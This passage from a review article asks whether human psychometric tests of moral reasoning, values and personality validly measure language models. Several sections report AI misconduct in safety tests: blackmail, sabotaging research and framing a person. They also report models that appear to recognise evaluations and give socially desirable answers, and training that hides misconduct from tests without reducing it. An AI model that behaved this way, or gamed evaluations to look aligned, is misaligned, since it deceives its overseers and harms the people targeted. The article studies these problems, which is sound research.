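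To check the programs, three people labelled the values in 200 of the free answers. They agreed with one another only moderately. The table shows each program's F1 score, where 1 is perfect, for detecting the values that at least two of the three people had marked.

| Scoring program | Answers compared | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| FULCRA | 91 | 0.81 |
| GPV's statements with DeBERTa | 200 | 0.63 |
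| GPV's statements with ValueLlama | 200 | 0.33 |

ValueLlama, which produced the study's main profiles, agreed least with the human labels. The comparison is somewhat unfair because those labels recorded only whether a value was present, while ValueLlama was trained to judge support and opposition as well. Even so, it missed so many values that the low correlations with free answers are hard to interpret. Some of the apparent inconsistency may come from ValueLlama's errors rather than from the models being tested.

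FULCRA's good result and Han and colleagues' finding that only 10% of its items matched their labels can both be true, because the two tests measured different things. The labels in *STONIC* record which values readers see in a text, while Han and colleagues tested whether people who hold a value agree with the text. FULCRA could be good at identifying the values readers see but useless for predicting who will agree with a text. It also finds several values in almost every answer, and its two highest scores are usually nearly identical, so researchers can use it to identify which values an answer touches on, but not which one matters most.

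### Models that act

Choosing an action in a questionnaire is still different from carrying it out. The models in *STONIC*, which did not include the strongest closed models, gave up nothing and affected nobody when they chose. Some tests that psychologists use to measure behaviour have the same limitation when given to language models. Yehudai and colleagues paired the Portrait Values Questionnaire with tasks including a game in which people weigh their own financial gain against a contribution to others. The game is informative about people because they have a use for the money, whereas a language model gives up nothing it could use when it chooses to be generous.

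A model acting as an agent can change things through software called a harness, which lets it use tools, see the results and decide what to do next. In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models this way, including the closed models GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They built 394 simulated workplaces and services and 4,335 tasks, which psychologists checked. Each task set two values against each other without mentioning the conflict. The researchers prepared two reference solutions for each task, one for each value, and another language model scored the agent's steps by how far they served each value.

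The tasks covered 28 systems of values, including Schwartz's. On Schwartz's values, the agents' average scores were highest for security (6.93), self-direction (6.80) and universalism (6.49), and lowest for hedonism (4.96), stimulation (5.00) and benevolence (5.23). Self-direction and universalism are also near the top when models fill in questionnaires. Benevolence usually is too, but here it was among the three lowest.

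The low score for benevolence doesn't show that the models care less about people than they claim. Benevolence covers only people close to oneself, and an agent that updates a company's records may have few chances to show it. Acting more kindly may also have required steps that nobody had asked for. A language model scored the agents, so the ranking depends on the scorer, just as the profiles from free text do.

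Dong and colleagues compared the agents' behaviour with the same models' answers to multiple-choice versions of the tasks, and found very different priorities. They did not compare the agents' behaviour with questionnaire ratings. The benchmark's label for Schwartz's values, "PVQ40", refers to the questionnaire the list of values came from, not to the models' scores on it. The study therefore shows that a model's choices can change when it has to carry them out, but not how well a questionnaire would have predicted what each agent did.

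The harness also made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked conformity seventh of Schwartz's ten values in ReAct, a basic harness, and second in OpenClaw, a widely used open-source one. Switching from ReAct to OpenClaw raised the conformity score by 2.62 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.12 for GPT-5.4 and 0.58 for Kimi K2.5. Some of this may be noise. The benchmark averages about 155 tasks per system of values, and if Schwartz's has that many, each of his ten values appears in only about 31.

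Dong and colleagues also tried to change how the agents ranked five moral concerns, including care, fairness and loyalty. They gave three models a new order to follow, either in an ordinary prompt or as a "skill", a set of instructions built into the harness. An average of 1.3 of the five concerns ended up in the intended place with the prompt, compared with 3.7 with the skill in each model's most responsive harness. With a skill in OpenAI's Codex harness, GPT-5.4 followed the new order exactly, moving care from last place to first and fairness to last.

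## Do tests built for people measure the same thing in a model?

A psychological test is a set of questions together with evidence about what the answers mean. For the DIT, that evidence includes the rise in scores over years of education. For Schwartz's questionnaires, it includes the value circle found in dozens of countries. All this evidence comes from people, so it applies to language models only if the questions work the same way for them. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) likens giving a language model a human test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean what it means in a person.

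The test items might not measure the trait in a model, or the model might not have the trait at all. The second objection is stronger for anxiety than for value priorities, since any model that has to choose between statements will favour some of them. But a model could favour statements about rights for reasons unrelated to moral development.

### Who is answering?

A P-score reported for GPT-4 could describe its answers to one prompt, the assistant character that answers by default, or the trained network, which can play many characters. The researcher's choice among these determines what to sample and which differences count as measurement error.

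| What the score describes | What to sample | What counts as error |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to one prompt | Repeated runs of that prompt | Random variation between runs |
| The default assistant | Many wordings, item orders and ordinary conversations | Differences between those wordings, orders and conversations, as well as between runs |
| The trained network | Many personas as well | The same, but differences between personas are part of the result |

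Suppose a model's benevolence score has a standard deviation of 0.4 between wordings of the prompt and 0.1 between runs of the same wording. With w wordings and n runs in total, the standard error of the average is

√(0.4²/w + 0.1²/n)

Ten runs of a single wording give a standard error of 0.40. Using the same number of queries to run ten wordings once each reduces it to 0.13. A researcher describing only the single prompt could ignore the first term, the variance between wordings, and report an error of 0.03. Han and Chua's small standard deviations for Claude and ChatGPT on the DIT-2 also leave out this variance, because every run used the same prompts.

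Another problem is that validating a test requires many respondents. In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) treated each model as a population and each response as a person drawn from it, but they acknowledge that this may be wrong. Other researchers create variation with personas, or count each model as one respondent. But many models descend from the same few pre-trained models, so 50 models may provide much less independent evidence than 50 people.

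The network and the assistant character can also give different answers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Anthropic's models on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. The trained models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a finished product. In a test story where an AI could sabotage research, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. A questionnaire that asks how similar a portrait is to "you" may therefore not measure quite the same respondent as one that asks about Claude.

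The most practical solution is to test the default assistant, since that is what most users talk to. The score then applies only to that role, and the researcher has to show that it holds across ordinary conversations.

### Do the items work the same way?

Psychologists call a test measurement invariant if respondents with the same level of a trait give the same pattern of answers, whatever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues write the condition as

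F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the answers, ξ is the trait, y is a particular level of it, g is the group and F is the distribution of answers. At any given level of the trait, the distribution of answers should be the same in every group. An item that breaks this rule shows differential item functioning. For example, if men and women with equally developed moral reasoning chose the post-conventional answer about the escaped prisoner at different rates, that item would favour one gender.

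In *Measuring Moral Reasoning using Moral Dilemmas*, Choi, Han and colleagues checked whether men and women of similar ability answered each item of the behavioural DIT differently, and whether any difference depended on their level of ability. The behavioural DIT is the short version that Han later gave to ChatGPT. The sample of 353 American students included 81 men and 271 women. Because the researchers tested many items, they required a p-value below 0.002, and no item met that threshold. With so few men, the study could have missed small biases. Such checks usually match respondents by their score on the test itself, so they would also miss a bias that affected every item equally.

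The same students' scores correlated at 0.71 with their scores on three stories from the original DIT, or 0.87 after correcting for unreliability. This correlation is good evidence that the two versions measure much the same thing in students, but it does not show that they do in a language model.

If each model counts as one respondent, no study has given the DIT to enough models for a similar comparison with people. Researchers could easily run an informal version by finding people with the same average score as GPT-4 and checking whether their scores differ as sharply between the student newspaper and escaped prisoner stories. If their scores differed less, GPT-4's total would not mean the same thing as theirs.

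#### Evidence from personality tests

Most direct tests of invariance in models use personality questionnaires. They rely on factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. In the simplest version, the answer to item i is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

The term αᵢ is the item's starting level, λᵢ is how strongly the answer follows the trait, and εᵢ is noise. If the λ values match between two groups, researchers can compare how the trait relates to other variables in each group. To compare the groups' average scores, they also need the α values to match.

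In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) found that models often agreed with opposite statements, such as being introverted and being extraverted. On a five-point scale, they measured how much higher a trait scored on items worded in its favour than on reversed items. The average difference was close to zero among about a million people, 0.6 for GPT-4, and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They then had the models answer another questionnaire as 100 different personas. In people, its items form five clear groups, one for each major personality trait, but none of the models reproduced this pattern.

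A factor model with one factor per trait fit GPT-4's answers about as well as people's. The comparative fit index, where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.78 for GPT-4 and 0.79 for people. Dividing each trait into its three known parts raised the human figure to 0.90 but lowered GPT-4's to 0.55. Yet Cronbach's alpha was higher for GPT-4 (0.92) than for people (0.87), so a high alpha doesn't show that a questionnaire measures the intended trait. This is another reason for caution about the very high alphas that Hadar-Shoval and colleagues reported for Schwartz's values.

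Peereboom and colleagues compared 365 British people with about 400 responses from each of three GPT models. The people's answers grouped roughly into the expected personality traits, although the fit was mediocre. In GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the largest factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items. Honesty and humility correlated at −0.57 with psychopathic traits in people and at +0.41 in GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty on average, so a researcher who looked only at averages might have called it dangerous.

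These results apply only partly to the DIT and Schwartz's questionnaires. The Portrait Values Questionnaire has no reversed items, and centring removes a general tendency to agree. The DIT's ranking prevents a respondent from agreeing with everything. Peereboom's samples came from one prompt at varying temperatures, so they differ mostly at random, as did the answers to Rozen and colleagues' basic prompt. Sühr's personas were short details, such as practising yoga or having a marketing job, which gave the models little basis for differences on all five traits. When Rozen and colleagues named a value in the prompt, a human-like circle did appear, although *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* suggests that the items' wording may account for some of it.

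#### One dimension across 45 questionnaires

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on values, personality, emotion and well-being. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and looked for what the scores had in common. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation between models. If the 45 scores had been unrelated, the largest dimension would have accounted for about 8%.

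Models at one end of this "Pinocchio dimension" tended to agree with statements about feelings, bodily sensations and other inner experiences. Those at the other end tended to deny them and give socially desirable answers. Models disagreed less about many of the relevant items when the prompt told them to answer as a typical human. A score that gave more weight to such items correlated at 0.86 with the dimension. So models may differ on questionnaires about separate traits partly because some are more likely to describe themselves as having experiences.

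This could affect a value profile. A model may give a low rating to a portrait of someone who enjoys life's pleasures because it avoids claiming to feel pleasure, even if it would readily recommend a holiday to a tired user. Centring would not correct this, because the reluctance affects hedonism more than values such as equality. Closely related models can also differ greatly on the dimension. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro −10.34, a gap of nearly two thirds of the range across all 50 models.

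Plisiecki and colleagues single out questionnaires on empathy, mindfulness, emotion regulation and personality as strongly linked to the dimension, so its effect on values may be smaller. Their interpretation is also incomplete, because six properties of the items that people rated, including desirability and reference to inner life, explained only 22% of the variation in how closely items followed the dimension.

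### Does the model recognise the test?

A model may have read a test's items and scoring rules in training. Tanmay and colleagues' new dilemmas reduced this problem for the DIT. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025), from the same group as Value Portrait, measured the problem for the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire and three other questionnaires. It tested 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows the average results for the Portrait Values Questionnaire.

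| Task | Models' average | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Write an item from its number (similarity to the original) | 0.37 | 0.41 for a short definition of the value |
| Fill in an item's missing key word | 57% correct | 41% for the model at the 10th percentile |
| Name the value that an item measures (F1 score) | 0.91 | 0.10 for guessing |
| Give the score for each answer option (average error) | 0.28 points | 1.94 for guessing |
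| Choose the answer that produces a requested score (average error) | 0.35 points | 2.17 for guessing |

Han and colleagues conclude that the models have detailed knowledge of the questionnaire and can adjust their answers to reach a chosen score. But only the first two tasks test memory, and on the first the average model did no better than a short definition would have. The other tasks mainly require comprehension, since someone who had never seen the questionnaire could tell that wanting to be rich indicates power and that "very much like me" would produce a high score. Giving the same tasks to a group of people would show how much of the models' success requires prior exposure. GPT-5's training data probably included the items, since the model filled in 79% of the missing words across all four questionnaires.

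A model that knows how to reach a score also doesn't necessarily try to reach one in an ordinary test. Song and colleagues came closer to testing this by rewriting questionnaire items so that the value or trait they measured was less obvious. The models then answered items on the same value or trait less consistently. This suggests some of the original consistency came from the models recognising what each item was about. But the disguised items may be worse measures, so people would need to answer both versions too, for comparison with the models.

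#### Giving the desirable answer

A model that recognises a test may give the answer that makes the best impression. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) varied the number of personality questions shown to models including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. The models gave more socially desirable answers when they saw more questions, and the bias remained after the questions were paraphrased and put in random order. The study concludes that models can infer when they are being evaluated. But a longer list of questions also changes the context in other ways, and Miotto and colleagues had already found that GPT-3's value profile changed when its earlier answers were kept in the prompt.

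Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured how much a model can change its scores. Nine models played 50 personas with known personality profiles and answered each questionnaire twice, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. The effect size is the average change in score across personas divided by the standard deviation of those changes. For example, if agreeableness rises by 0.8 on average and the changes have a standard deviation of 0.4, the effect size is 2.

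With ordinary ratings, every model showed a large shift. The researchers then arranged the same 60 statements in 30 pairs, matching each statement with an equally desirable one about a different trait, so a respondent might have to choose between being well organised and being imaginative. Pairing made the shift much smaller, and the scores still largely reflected the personas' intended profiles. The experiment measured how much models can improve their image when asked to, so it doesn't show how much they do so unprompted.

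Researchers could build a similar test for values, but it would be difficult because portraits of people seeking power are rarely as admirable as portraits of people seeking justice. This makes it hard to match portraits for desirability on some of the most important conflicts in the value circle. Centring the scores does not fix this, because desirability raises some values more than others. The DIT's ranking has the same weakness if respondents find post-conventional statements more admirable than the rest.

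A socially desirable answer, such as one that makes an assistant look considerate, may still describe how the assistant usually behaves, because developers train assistants to respond in ways that people approve of. If it does, the assistant should be just as considerate when it writes advice or carries out a task, but comparisons of models' questionnaire answers with their writing give little evidence of this.

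### What if developers trained for the score?

Kutasov and colleagues studied a safety problem, but their results show what could also happen with a questionnaire. Their tests give an AI with a strong goal the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The team trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant did nothing wrong. Misconduct on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also contained explicit ethical reasoning, it fell to about 3%.

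However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training makes misconduct harder to detect but does little to reduce it overall.

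A developer could easily do the same with the DIT by writing thousands of dilemmas with 12 considerations each and training a model to rank the post-conventional considerations highest. The model's P-score might approach the maximum of 95 without any change in its advice about a dying parent or a dishonest colleague. The score would then no longer distinguish a model that weighs principles carefully from one that has learned the format. Even if the training carried over to ordinary conversations, the result might be undesirable. To get the maximum score, a respondent must put principles ahead of personal ties and existing rules in every story, even where a promise to a friend should reasonably come first.

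A value profile would be even easier to manipulate, because the PVQ-RR has only 57 items and its scoring is public. A developer could train a model to answer that it is unlike every person the test describes as valuing power, and then advertise the result. The same model might still seek control when managing a company's accounts.

Training can also change behaviour beyond what the test measures. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which users faced ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave careful advice. The model matched their best result from training on test-like scenarios, using a much smaller dataset, and did better on the broader audit. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports that rewarding models for beneficial traits improved seemingly unrelated behaviour and made the models harder to steer towards harm.

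Such effects do not always extend far. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs affected behaviour on tests close to the training material. On chat tests, the two kinds of document produced similar scores, and on agent tests, neither made a difference compared with training without them. A developer who trains a model on moral dilemmas should therefore judge the result with measures kept out of the training, including tasks in a different format.

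### Can a score be useful without measuring the human trait?

Researchers can treat a model's score as a description of its responses without claiming that it measures an underlying trait. Ye and colleagues use the word "value" in this descriptive sense. Read this way, Claude 4.1's lower P-score means only that it gave post-conventional statements fewer ranking points than Claude 4 did in Han and Chua's test. Concluding that Claude 4.1's moral reasoning is less developed would require evidence that the test measures the same thing in models as in people, and that evidence is still missing.

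The descriptive reading weakens many of the objections in *Position*. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can rank models usefully. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks, the models' accuracies changed but their ranking mostly stayed the same. Sühr and colleagues add that such rankings are stable only for models trained on the same data, which is seldom true of chatbots from different companies.

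Two versions of a model should be compared using the same prompts, with the items shuffled, and a difference in their scores counts only if it is larger than the variation between wordings. The items also have to measure the same thing in both versions. If an update makes a model less willing to describe itself as having feelings, its hedonism score may fall even though its advice about pleasure hasn't changed. Giving both versions a task that doesn't ask about themselves would help rule this out.

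To show that a questionnaire score predicts a model's behaviour, a researcher should choose the behaviour in advance, measure it separately from the questionnaire, and test the prediction on models that played no part in developing the method. The score should also predict the behaviour better than simpler measures, such as a model's size or general ability. The number of models matters too, because a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant with ten models, but only about 0.28 with 50.

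Existing tests seldom meet this standard. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) examined questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. Reversing the answer options made the scores unreliable, and the scores correlated only weakly, or even negatively, with the models' behaviour. Ratings can be more useful for predicting another structured answer about the same situation. In *STONIC*, models' ratings of responses predicted their choices between those responses fairly well.

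The human distribution of stages that Kasat and colleagues used can serve as a baseline for models only if a stage 5 label identifies the same kind of answer in people and models. Researchers could test this by having a language model rewrite people's answers in its own style, without changing the reasons, and checking whether the stage scores rise.
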